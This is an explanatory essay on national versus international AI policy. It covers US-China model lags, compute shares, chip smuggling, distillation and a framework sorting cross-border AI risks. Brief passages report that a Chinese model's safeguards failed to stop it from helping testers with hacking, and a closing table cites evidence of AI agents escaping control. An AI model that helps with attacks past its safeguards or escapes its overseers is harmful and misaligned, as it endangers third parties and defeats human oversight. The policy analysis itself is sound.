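# National or International AI Policy: Uneven Development and the Argument from Cross-Border Risk

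## The argument and the terms it uses

AI policy covers the laws, standards and agreements through which governments influence how people build and use artificial intelligence. Most of it comes from individual countries or from the European Union, which legislates much as a country does. A small number of companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the most capable systems, but people nearly everywhere use them, and some of the harm can occur far from the developer. Governments and researchers therefore disagree about which AI rules should be national and which international.

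A recent American bill makes a good test case. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill on 23 September 2026 to ban "superintelligence" and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency has written safety rules, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Anyone who tried to get round the ban would face up to 20 years in prison.

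If Congress passes the bill and a laboratory in China continues the kind of training that has become a crime in the United States, Americans will have given something up, and it is not obvious how much safer they or anyone else will be. Casar has already heard this objection from some people, including in the tech industry, who oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. He and Sanders seem to take the objection seriously, because their bill would also commit the United States to seek agreements, allied coordination and export controls against superintelligence anywhere in the world.

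### The argument step by step

The objection is based on the spillover argument. A spillover is an effect of one country's AI activity on people in another country who had no say in it. The argument has four premises.

| | Step | Kind of claim | Section with the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Several countries can build dangerous AI systems. | Empirical | Measuring how far apart countries are in AI |
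| 2 | Some of the harm reaches people outside the country of origin. | Empirical | Sorting the AI risks that cross borders from those that do not |
| 3 | A national rule binds only activity within that country's reach. | Partly legal, partly empirical | Estimating how much risk a national restriction removes; Deciding what to do without waiting for other countries |
| 4 | Restraint by one country may raise the others' share or speed. | Empirical | Estimating how much risk a national restriction removes; Estimating how long the leading country can slow down alone |
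| 5 | Therefore rules for those risks should be international. | A judgement about costs and benefits | Weighing sovereignty and the costs of international rules; Choosing an international agreement and checking that it is kept |

### Who can build dangerous systems

"Dangerous systems" mostly means frontier AI: the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a small number of developers build. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were examples at the end of 2025. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) uses "frontier AI" a little differently, for any broadly trained model capable enough to threaten public safety. The two definitions diverge over time. A model that led the world two years ago no longer meets the first, but it still meets the second if it can help somebody design a pathogen, and more countries can probably build its equal by now.

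How many countries qualify depends on what one counts. Trager and colleagues reproduced a tally in which ten countries had produced at least one significant machine learning system in 2022, with 16 systems from the United States, eight from the United Kingdom and three from China. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) attributes 64.5% of "notable" models in 2024 to the United States and 24.2% to China. These counts track prominence (citations, users, training cost, benchmark records), which is a poor proxy for danger, and they don't show how far the second country trails the first. They do show that no country has a monopoly on advanced AI, though the most advanced systems may still come from only two countries.

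There are few builders partly because developers need a lot of compute, the computing power used to train and run models, which comes mostly from specialised chips. Regulators sometimes apply a rule only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Using a finished one costs far less, so Trager and colleagues expected people in many states to obtain dangerous capabilities that they could never have developed themselves. The easiest way is to use an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek-V3.2 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of such a model, and they cannot be recalled after release. The first premise, as people usually put it, is therefore somewhat too narrow, because a country can be a source of risk without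 being able to build frontier systems.

### Whom the harm reaches

Economists' older word for a spillover is "externality", a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the activity that produced it. If a fraudster in one country uses another country's model to write phishing emails to pensioners in a third, the pensioners' losses are an externality of the model's development. Bengio and colleagues make the usual point that companies have too little reason to spend money preventing harm they don't bear. Much the same is true of governments, since the pensioners don't vote in the country where the model was developed.

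Trager and colleagues list several ways harm from AI can cross borders. Anyone online can reach many models through a web interface. Thieves can copy a model exactly, because it is a digital file. Someone can release a biological or chemical agent far from where an AI system helped design it. Governments accepted the general point in the Bletchley Declaration, issued at the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023, calling many of the risks "inherently international in nature". *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) starts from that phrase to argue that states have an international obligation to regulate AI.

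The word "many" limits that claim. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020), an earlier proposal for global coordination, recommends that the scope of regulation match the reach of the externality. This principle is sensible, and it supports international rules for harms that cross borders but gives no reason for them when a harm stays inside one country.

### How far a national rule reaches

A country's law binds only what the country can reach, but that reach often extends beyond its border. CeSIA's *International Governance*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, gives the example of an American company that makes facial recognition for public spaces. The EU's AI Act could class the product as high-risk, which would bring strict requirements on data quality, documentation and human oversight. The company could build one version for Europe and another for everyone else,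 but it may well find it cheaper to meet the European standard everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect. It also has a second form, in which other governments copy the European law.

The effect depends on a company's wish to sell in the regulated market. It should have much less influence on a laboratory that trains models for its own government, or on one that publishes its weights and doesn't need European customers. It also requires the regulating country to have a large market. In September 2026, more than 70 British MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back a ban on superintelligence, as Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. The government replied that this was not the right approach. A British ban by itself would have had no direct force in the two countries that produced nearly nine in ten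 of 2024's notable models.

### What the others do next

The fourth premise is the hardest to check because it is a prediction about how others will react. Some developers may turn to regulatory arbitrage, which means moving development or deployment to the country with the weakest rules, for example by shifting training runs abroad to escape a licensing law. Customers may switch to foreign suppliers. Other governments may loosen their own rules, or delay adopting any, to give their companies an advantage. Trager and colleagues warn that this can become a "race to the bottom".

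CeSIA cites American export controls on satellite technology in the 1990s as a precedent. Over a decade, the US market share fell from 73% to 25%, while China developed its own capability faster. The case is suggestive but doesn't fit very well, because those controls restricted what American firms could sell abroad and left them free to build. Losing market share is also a commercial harm, which may or may not come with greater danger.

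The race to the bottom arises from what social scientists call a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but each does better by pressing on, whatever the others do. Two countries might both want six months of testing before every release but skip it because each fears the other will. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the same problem for institutions that favour stronger safeguards but worry about faster competitors. Shared rules are the standard remedy, and *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* recommends them for this reason.

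The diagnosis holds only if each side prefers joint restraint to a race, and some leaders may not. Roll Call reported that, in the week Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill, President Donald Trump said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was well ahead of China and would stay there. To someone who sees AI this way, an agreement to slow down looks like a concession by the winning side. Smaller bargains may still be possible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of a meeting of scientists from several regions, identifies some work that is in the interest of competitors too, such as risk evaluations, risk-management standards and certain ways of verifying what the other side is doing.

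### "Not enough" and "pointless"

People who argue about national AI rules often confuse the weak conclusion that these rules are not enough with the strong conclusion that they are pointless.

The weak conclusion needs only the first three premises. If several countries can build dangerous systems, harm crosses borders, and a law has limited reach, then some of the risk will remain after any one country has done its best, even if no foreign laboratory changes its plans. The strong conclusion needs the fourth premise in an extreme form. If a ban removes ten units of risk at home and rivals respond by adding three, total risk still falls by seven. For the ban to achieve nothing, rivals would have to add all ten. Leakage is the share of the domestic reduction that rivals cancel, and its size in practice has to be estimated.

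Trager and colleagues hold the weak conclusion. They write that domestic regulation "is not sufficient", and they also want states to build up domestic regulators, on whom their scheme relies. CeSIA answers "no, not effectively" to the question of whether countries can simply regulate within their own borders. The strong conclusion fits poorly with the chapter's own account of how far European law can reach, though a quick reading of that answer might suggest it.

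In September 2026, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, came closer to the strong version when he ruled out a moratorium because it would cost the United States its advantage over China, as reported in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026). His worry is about America's position rather than the total risk. A pause could weaken a country's position and still make everyone safer, or the reverse. Johnson also said that AI companies can regulate themselves. So the belief that rivals will race ahead leads some people to want a treaty and others to want no binding rule, and that belief alone is not enough to show which of them is right.

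A related confusion is to mistake a proposal for an international agreement for a proposal for unilateral policy, meaning a rule that one country adopts without waiting for others to do the same. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* is a satirical dialogue in which one speaker keeps proposing a negotiated, mutually enforceable pause with China. The other keeps replying that a unilateral pause would be a disaster, even though the first speaker agrees that it would.

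A unilateral pause can be conditional, with training resuming if nobody else follows. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, argues that the usual objections fail against this kind of pause. He is writing about companies, and he concedes that such a promise is awkward for them because they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what others are doing. The idea applies reasonably well to countries. A conditional national pause starts out unilateral, but other countries may join, so it avoids the objections that it is pointless and that it concedes the race permanently, provided the country really would resume training if no others joined.

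### From national shortfall to international rule

Step 5 doesn't follow from the weak conclusion. Even if national rules fall short, international ones might not do better. The argument also needs the premise that governments can agree on a rule that covers the developers who matter, and that the benefit is worth what they give up for it. Its supporters often leave this premise unstated.

Bengio and colleagues treat both sides of this more evenly than most. More than 100 experts contributed to their report, which makes no policy recommendations, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. They name four problems that are harder for countries to handle without coordination: externalities, regulatory arbitrage, uneven capacity (some governments can supervise AI much better than others), and incompatible national standards, which can fragment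 markets or make safety measures less effective. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, adds that checking compliance with an agreement will probably take cooperation across borders, because the supply chain for AI hardware is global.

But Bengio and colleagues also describe drawbacks to international coordination. It constrains national sovereignty, leaves countries less room to try different rules or fit rules to their own economies, cultures and institutions, and can mean long negotiations among governments that want different things.

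The loss of experiment and the delay look especially serious for AI. By the report's own account, evidence on which risk management practices work is still limited, and if every country followed the same rule, there would be no other to compare it with. Major legislation typically takes years even within a single country, while the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month. For instance, some current rules apply above a threshold of training compute, but developers have since learned to get better results by using more compute when a model is running, which weakens the threshold. Such a rule would be harder to update in a treaty than in a national statute, because amending a treaty means going back to every party. Bengio and colleagues conclude only that it remains an open problem whether, where and in what form coordination is necessary.

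Trager and colleagues had tried to keep these costs down as early as August 2023, before the first AI Safety Summit. They proposed an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions and leave national regulators to supervise individual companies. States would agree on minimum standards for civilian frontier AI, and the organisation would then check whether each country's regulation met them. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. The model is civil aviation, where an international body sets standards and national authorities apply them.

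Their most ingenious suggestion addresses enforcement, which usually fails because each state would rather leave the punishing to others. Under one version of the plan, a country would have to write the trade penalties into its own law before it could receive a certificate. Punishment would then be the default, and states would have to act together to prevent it.

Under the scheme, countries could still have different laws on privacy, for example, so long as they met the minimum on public safety. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, published three years later, also argues that coordination requires attention to the gaps between countries' regulations but doesn't require identical regulation everywhere. Allowing these differences removes much of the worry about sovereignty and experiment, but it makes the agreement narrower. The plan leaves out military AI on the grounds that progress there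 would be slower and harder. It also relies on the threat of losing access to markets, and the strength of that threat depends on who joins. If the United States or China stayed outside, the members would have to give up products built on some of the best AI in the world to carry out the threat.

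## Measuring how far apart countries are in AI

A country's lead in a given capability is the number of months a follower will need to reach the leader's current level. Nobody can observe this directly because the follower hasn't reached that level yet. Analysts instead measure how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level. This lag equals the lead only if both countries keep moving at the same pace. The follower will need more time than the lag suggests if it loses access to chips, and less if it finds a shortcut.

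Most published figures compare American models with Chinese ones. But a country also needs chips, factories to make them, firms and people who use AI, and officials who can test and regulate it. China is roughly half a year behind the United States on models, much further behind on chips, and ahead on electricity.

### The lag between the best models

The research group Epoch AI combines benchmark results into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, every leading model since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

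DeepSeek-V3.2 came out on 1 December 2025 and scored 144.6. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached almost exactly that score at the end of March, so the lag was eight months. The lag can also be estimated by dividing the gap in scores by the rate of progress. Gemini 3 Pro, the best model at the time, was 9.4 points ahead of DeepSeek-V3.2. Epoch AI found that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before they answer. Dividing 9.4 by 14 gives about two thirds of a year, which is also eight months. The two estimates agree partly by luck, because the margin of error on DeepSeek's score covers about six points, or more than five months of progress.

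Scores rarely match as neatly as this, since each company releases a model only every few weeks or months. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that counting from the leader's last model that the follower has beaten overstates the lag, while counting from the leader's next model above it understates the lag. For DeepSeek-V3.2, counting from the model below (OpenAI's o1, from December 2024) would have given eleven and a half months instead of eight. The analyst prefers to fit a smooth line to each side's scores and compare the lines.

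Most estimates from 2026 put Chinese models three to nine months behind American ones. In April, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tested only hacking skills. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that it found two recent Chinese open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. It had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. In November, Dan Wang estimated the gap at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

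A shorter lag doesn't necessarily mean a smaller difference in ability. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi guessed that a leading Chinese model was about six months behind, a shorter lag than before, but added that "the months are denser now". Epoch AI's numbers fit this. It found that since January 2026, the best open-weight models have lagged closed ones by four months on average, with an average score gap of eight points. At the frontier's earlier rate of 14 points a year, gaining eight points would take about seven months. The frontier has therefore probably been rising faster, and four months in 2026 may bring as much progress as seven did in 2025.

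### One model, several gaps

The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026. The model scored 55 on version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index, a widely used composite of tests (Artificial Analysis, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 5 of the index four days later. It also launched a Progress Index, which tracks capability over time on one scale. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that Kimi reached the level of a closed American model on the Progress Index 93 days after that model. Moonshot also published its own test results.

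| Measure | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Best American model | Kimi's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding), run by Artificial Analysis | 67% | Below 67% | First |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, Moonshot's figures | 65.7% | 66.4% | 0.7 points behind |
| Intelligence Index, version 4.3 | 55 | About 58 | 3 points behind |
| Intelligence Index, version 5 | 46 | 58 | 12 points behind |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks) | 34% | 63% | 29 points behind |
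| HLE-Diamond (expert-level questions) | 37% | 68% | 31 points behind |
| Progress Index | | | 93 days behind |

Artificial Analysis scored the same model in versions 4.3 and 5 of its index, but used different tests. Version 5 dropped three tests, added harder ones in coding and science, and for the first time gave most of the weight (60%) to tests with private questions or answers. Developers can train on questions that resemble a public test, whether they mean to or not, so the larger gap in version 5 is probably closer to the truth. Zvi suspected that the previous model, Kimi K3, also did better on benchmarks than in practice.

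Scores also depend on the effort setting. Claude Opus 5.5, the top American model in the new version, scored 58 with no limit on computation but only 35 on its lowest setting, below Kimi's 46. A comparison that gives one country's model more computation than the other's can easily put the wrong country ahead.

The size of the gap also depends on which ability is measured. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) ranked the model of that name second in the world at office work such as spreadsheets and presentations, just behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The same month, the British and American testing bodies' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the newest frontier models at hacking tasks. Governments should use the measure that fits their concern, such as hacking results for attacks on hospitals or office-work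 rankings for effects on office jobs.

The Progress Index also suggests that comparing countries can hide large differences between companies within them. According to EconoTimes, Amazon's model Ergo took 177 days to match Claude Fable 5, almost twice the 93 days Kimi took, even though Amazon is American and has plenty of money. Much of what people call the American lead belongs to a few companies. When version 5 of the index came out, Anthropic and OpenAI held all top five places.

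All these figures leave out models that the public can't use. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. One of them, the maker of the Firefox browser, then fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay on competition with China. If the leader's best private model is *x* months ahead of its best public one, and the follower's is *y* months ahead, the true lag is the public lag plus *x* minus *y*. The public lag understates the American lead if American companies' private models are further ahead of their public ones than Chinese companies' are. That seems likely for hacking skills, but it is hard to confirm because outsiders don't know *x* or *y*.

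### Compute and the factories behind it

The gap in compute is much wider than the gap in models. Epoch AI estimates that the United States has acquired 72% of the world's new AI compute since 2022, and 78% in the first half of 2026, as 何 (2026) reported in October in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. China's share is about 10% by computing power but 18% by number of chips, because China relies more on weaker chips. Epoch AI based its estimate on customs records, since nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging. Wang similarly estimates the American advantage at about seven to one.

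Customs records can miss chips that change hands later. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power ended up in China. A Chinese company may also use chips it doesn't own by renting them in another country. China's developers probably have more compute than the 10% suggests.

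Analysts measure chip production by multiplying the performance of each chip by the number made. By this measure, Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce roughly 4% as much compute as the American company Nvidia, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). Anthropic's essay also gives a figure of 4% for 2026, and a forecast of 2% for 2027.

An older estimate of the gap was much larger. Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, told a Senate committee that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that American companies probably made a hundred times as many. Multiplying the two gives a factor of 400. He counted all American designs, not just Nvidia's, but this can hardly explain the sixteenfold difference between the estimates. Chhabra is Anthropic's head of national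 security and was arguing for tighter chip controls, so the Epoch AI figure seems more reliable.

Factories in Taiwan make most of these American-designed chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. A ranking by factory location would therefore put Taiwan first and count the United States as a dependent customer. China does better on other inputs. Chhabra reports that it added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times what the United States added, and that its manufacturing base is more than twice the size of the American one.

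### Who uses AI and who pays for it

A country can trail others in building AI models and still benefit more from using them, so Chhabra treats adoption by firms and government as a separate contest. Adoption is also the hardest contest to measure. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) points out that national figures on demand for AI aren't comparable unless they use the same definitions and cover the same period. One survey may count a firm as a user if a single employee has tried a chatbot, while another may count only firms that have changed how they make things because of AI.

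The available comparisons suggest that China is strong in factories and machines. An American think tank that surveyed 1,181 Chinese and American firms was impressed by China's use of AI in the physical world, according to *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (Zhou, 2026). The Stanford AI Index, a yearly statistical report, also puts China ahead in robots, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). These comparisons don't show how many months one country is behind another, and there is even less evidence for most other countries.

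The 2026 AI Index puts American private investment in AI at $285.9 billion. Comparing only private investment overstates the American lead over China, because the Chinese state has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips.

### Who can test and regulate it

A government that wants to regulate AI needs both the legal power to do so and people who understand the systems, and it may have one without the other. Prabhakar and colleagues compared the policies of seven countries and the European Union as of August 2026. The AI Act gives the EU the strongest legal basis, but the EU has already revised the timetable for several of the obligations on high-risk systems, and Brussels shares enforcement with the member states. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, though it has one of the world's best testing bodies. Japan passed an AI law in 2025 that relies on guidance and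 public disclosure, with no penalties for companies. It also runs a public supercomputer with 6,128 advanced Nvidia chips, which could help it test models independently. Singapore relies on voluntary frameworks and is trying to train people, with a target of 15,000 AI practitioners by 2028.

The study rates policies as written and doesn't estimate how well governments enforce them. There is at least some practical evidence on testing. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint results between those dates, while the company could still have withheld the weights. Few other governments could do this. Britain did it with a small share of the world's compute, so skilled staff and access to models probably matter more for testing than the size of the national AI industry. A state that depends on imported chips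 and foreign cloud providers has fewer resources, and Prabhakar and colleagues note that it needs lawyers and auditors as well as engineers.

### How followers catch up

China has perhaps a seventh of America's compute but lags by only half a year, partly because a follower needs fewer resources when it already knows that an approach works. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, scored higher than the smaller of them on Epoch AI's index. DeepSeek published how it had trained R1, so other developers could learn from it in turn. Each country learns from the other's research, and the AI Index credits China with 41% of the top AI papers.

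Countries that are behind can also start from an open-weight model and train it further. This helps the countries furthest behind more than it helps China. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scored 139.6 on Epoch AI's index, but the Chinese company Alibaba had already released one that scored 145.3.

The most bitter dispute is about distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers, so it doesn't have to work out for itself what a good answer looks like. The developer can do this without stealing the stronger model's weights, as long as it has enough access to ask the questions.

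Anthropic says that Chinese companies have stayed close through talent, loopholes in the chip controls and large-scale distillation. In its essay, it roughly estimated that the American lead was "at least several months" in May 2026, and that closing the loopholes and stopping distillation might extend it to 12 to 24 months. On those numbers, the loopholes and distillation together save Chinese companies something like half a year to a year and a half. This is better read as an upper estimate, because Anthropic competes with these companies and wants the stricter policy.

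Moonshot replies that K3's improvement came from its own changes to the model's design. The commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, adds that K3.1 Pro improved again after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation, and calls this the most direct counterexample to the idea that Chinese models owe everything to distillation. This is evidence against that extreme claim, but K3.1 Pro was developed from K3 and could still benefit from earlier distillation, and the defences may not have worked very well.

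Kimi K3's uneven abilities are another clue that it was partly distilled from other models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain its weakness at hacking. This is somewhat plausible, because a model can't learn from answers that the original model refuses to give. Zvi judged K3 "somewhat distilled" and thought it was closer to the frontier in the later stages of training, where distillation helps most, than in the basic training that takes the most compute. However, tuning a model for office work would produce a similar pattern, so the evidence supports some distillation but doesn't show how much.

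Access to rented chips may matter as much. In late November, EconoTimes reported that new American limits on access to advanced computing could lengthen the time between Moonshot's releases from six months to a year or more, and could delay the next model from its rival Z.ai until 2027. If these delays happen, they will be better evidence of dependence than the companies' statements about each other.

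### Countries that build no frontier models

Most countries do not appear on these scales. Epoch AI's table of leading models up to the end of 2025 is almost entirely American and Chinese. Google DeepMind's models count for both the United States and Britain, and France has a few entries from the company Mistral. Mistral Medium 3, from May 2025, scored 134.9, about 12 points below the best American model at the time and four below DeepSeek's January 2025 model. Countries other than the United States and China account for less than a fifth of the world's recent compute supply.

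Countries with no AI industry still use the models, and other people can use the models against them. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from helping British and American testers with hacking. Moonshot posted the weights of K3's successor on 4 November. The lag between Chinese and American models therefore matters to these countries for reasons that have little to do with who is winning. It is roughly the time between when a dangerous skill first appears in a closed model, whose owner can monitor and cut off users, and when it appears in one that nobody can recall. UK AISI measured this at four to seven months for hacking, and a little longer for extended attacks.

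### Common errors

The most common error is to treat one leaderboard as a measure of national power. The day after Kimi K3 came out, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) cited the model's win in a test of front-end coding (work on the visible parts of websites and apps). The next day, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) softened this to "all but erased". A model can win that test even if its country has a tenth of the world's compute and the model is far behind others at hacking.

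Percentages can mislead in the same way. The AI Index found a performance gap of 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models, which many people read as parity. Artificial Analysis's test of office work uses Elo ratings, as in chess, where only the difference in points between two ratings is meaningful. Claude Fable 5 scored 1574 and Kimi K3 scored 1543, a gap of 31 points, or 2%. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would reduce the gap to 1.2% without changing how the models compare. On the usual Elo scale, a 31-point lead means that the higher-rated model wins about 54% of the time.

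Figures on AI go out of date quickly. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, puts the growth of AI compute at 3.3 times a year. At that rate, a country that had 10% of the world's total two years ago and has built nothing since would now have about 1%. Prabhakar and colleagues, writing in August 2026, still quote the 2024 figure for American private AI investment, $109.1 billion, which is well under half the figure in the newer AI Index. Scores on the same index may not be comparable over time either. Kimi K3 scored 57 on the Intelligence Index in July and its improved successor scored 55 in October, presumably because Artificial Analysis had revised the tests in between.

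People also count compute that has not been built yet. Governments and companies announce budgets and data centres years ahead, and public sources rarely show how much of the hardware exists or how fully it is used. Prabhakar and colleagues therefore do not add documented facilities and commitments into national totals. Huawei, for example, has published plans for more powerful chips and for systems that link far more of them, and in September 2026 it presented a faster schedule. Somala and Bye expect large improvements by 2030 but think Huawei is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia, because export controls restrict what it most needs to expand production.

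## Sorting the AI risks that cross borders from those that do not

A country that builds no frontier AI can still be harmed by other countries' systems, but this doesn't make every AI risk an international problem. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, describes how ChatGPT falsely linked an Australian mayor to a foreign bribery scandal. The mayor considered suing OpenAI, an American company, for defamation, which raised hard questions about which country's courts should hear the case and whose law should apply. The claim never went ahead. Although the harm crossed a border, a treaty on AI development would be an odd response to it.

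A better way to sort risks is to ask how the harm travels, and then which country can stop it, the one it comes from or the one it reaches.

### How harm travels and who can stop it

Downloadable (open-weight) models are the hardest to control. The country of origin can delay or forbid the release, but it can't recall the model afterward. A country harmed by the model can punish people who misuse it on its own territory, but can do little about users elsewhere.

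A service sold abroad leaves both countries with more control. The provider runs the model on its own computers, so it can watch for abuse and cut off customers, and its government can require it to do so. The importing country can set conditions of sale. For example, the EU's AI Office was due to gain the power in August 2026 to demand information from developers and, where necessary, access to their models, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Forty of the office's 140 staff work on AI safety, and most importing countries would struggle to find that many.

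The two channels can also combine. Tran imagines a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on a free American model. If the chatbot gives patients bad advice, the company's government can hold it responsible fairly easily, while the American developer's responsibility is unsettled. That government can still prevent most of the damage by regulating the local company.

Harm can also reach a country that never bought or downloaded the AI system, through a physical or digital effect such as a pathogen or a cyberattack. That country can vaccinate people or repair its software, but preventing the attack altogether usually requires action where the system is built or used. That place may be hard to identify. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists weak cross-border tracing and a lack of standard procedures for police cooperation among current gaps.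 It suggests as a model the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, under which countries share evidence.

The last channel is pressure on rivals, which can start a race to the bottom without any harmful system crossing a border. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a 2026 petition called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked Washington to back an international framework for pacing, which means deliberately slowing capabilities to give safety work time to keep up. They said competition prevents any laboratory from easing off alone. The petition is good evidence that people inside the companies feel the pressure, but weaker evidence about which precautions they skip because of it. Neither country can remove the pressure by itself, since each is reacting to the other.

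If a country can protect itself from a harm without too much expense or disruption, it has little need for an international rule. The case for one is much stronger when only the country of origin can act and most of the people at risk live elsewhere. About 4% of the world's people live in the United States. If an American AI model helped somebody make a pathogen that killed the same share of people in every country, a government that counted only American deaths would count about one in 25. Those American deaths could still be more than enough to justify strict rules at home.

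Tran sorts risks by their complexity and by how quickly somebody has to respond. Attacks on critical infrastructure and financial crises are complex and demand a fast response, whereas environmental damage is complex but slow. A government that could stop a fast-moving harm may not manage it in time without arrangements made beforehand. One such arrangement is the EU's Civil Protection Mechanism, which obliges member states to share resources in an emergency.

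### Which policies are worth making international

*What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar test to policies instead of risks. It uses four factors that give states a reason to cooperate: cross-border externalities, regulatory arbitrage, uneven governance capacity and interoperability, which is the need for national systems to work together. These closely match the four problems that Bengio and colleagues listed in 2026. Stephen Clare worked on both. The 2024 paper then rates nine policy areas.

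| Policy area | What it covers | Benefit of internationalising |
|---|---|---|
| Compute-provider oversight | Rules for companies that supply computing power | Strong |
| Content provenance | Records of where a picture, video or text came from | Strong |
| Model evaluations | Tests of what a model can do | Strong |
| Incident monitoring | Collecting reports of AI systems going wrong | Strong |
| Risk management protocols | The steps developers take to find and reduce risks | Strong |
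| Data privacy | Protection of personal data | Lower or mixed |
| Data provenance | Records of where training data came from | Lower or mixed |
| Chip distribution | Who can obtain AI chips | Lower or mixed |
| Bias mitigation | Reducing unfair treatment of particular groups | Lower or mixed |

Most of these ratings are easy to understand. A developer that can't rent computing power in one country may be able to rent it in another, so oversight of the providers works better if countries share it. A label on a fake video is of little use if phones in the next country can't read it. The rating for chips is more surprising, given how much chips affect who can build frontier AI. One possible reason is that countries that control the supply gain from deciding alone whom to sell to.

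*What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, a summary from the Centre for Future Generations, one of the organisations behind the study, concludes that the four weaker areas should be governed nationally or with less internationalisation. This leaves room for limited cooperation. For instance, countries can have different privacy laws while their regulators agree on how to handle a complaint that involves two countries. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* warns that conflicting national approaches cause significant difficulties for anyone subject to more than one.

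The framework has some limits. All four factors are reasons to cooperate, so a government still has to weigh the drawbacks against them. The ratings also date from November 2024, before most of the evidence on AI agents. Differences in rules can also cause problems other than arbitrage. Marwala (2026), in *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, fears a two-tier world in which some countries and companies control the technology and the rest follow rules that others set. International rules could easily produce the same result if the leading countries write them.

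Because the framework rates policies, a reader worried about a particular danger has to work out which policies would reduce it. Shared model evaluations, for example, could help reduce the risks of cyberattacks, biological misuse and loss of control, so a single agreement on testing might do more than three separate agreements, one for each danger.

### Six risks

The table applies the questions about channels and control to six risks, starting with the most domestic.

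| Risk | Main channel | Who can best stop it | Evidence of harm across borders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased welfare or hiring decisions | Service sold abroad | The country where the decisions are made | Weak |
| Job loss | Service sold abroad | Neither entirely; the harmed country can soften it | Weak |
| Cyberattack | Digital effect, often through a service or downloadable model | The country of the developer or the attacker | Strong |
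| Biological misuse | Physical effect | The country of the developer or the attacker | Indirect |
| Military AI | Physical effect and pressure on rivals | The country that deploys it | Mostly hypothetical |
| Loss of control over AI agents | Digital effect | The country where the developer runs them | Strong for escapes, weak for harm abroad |

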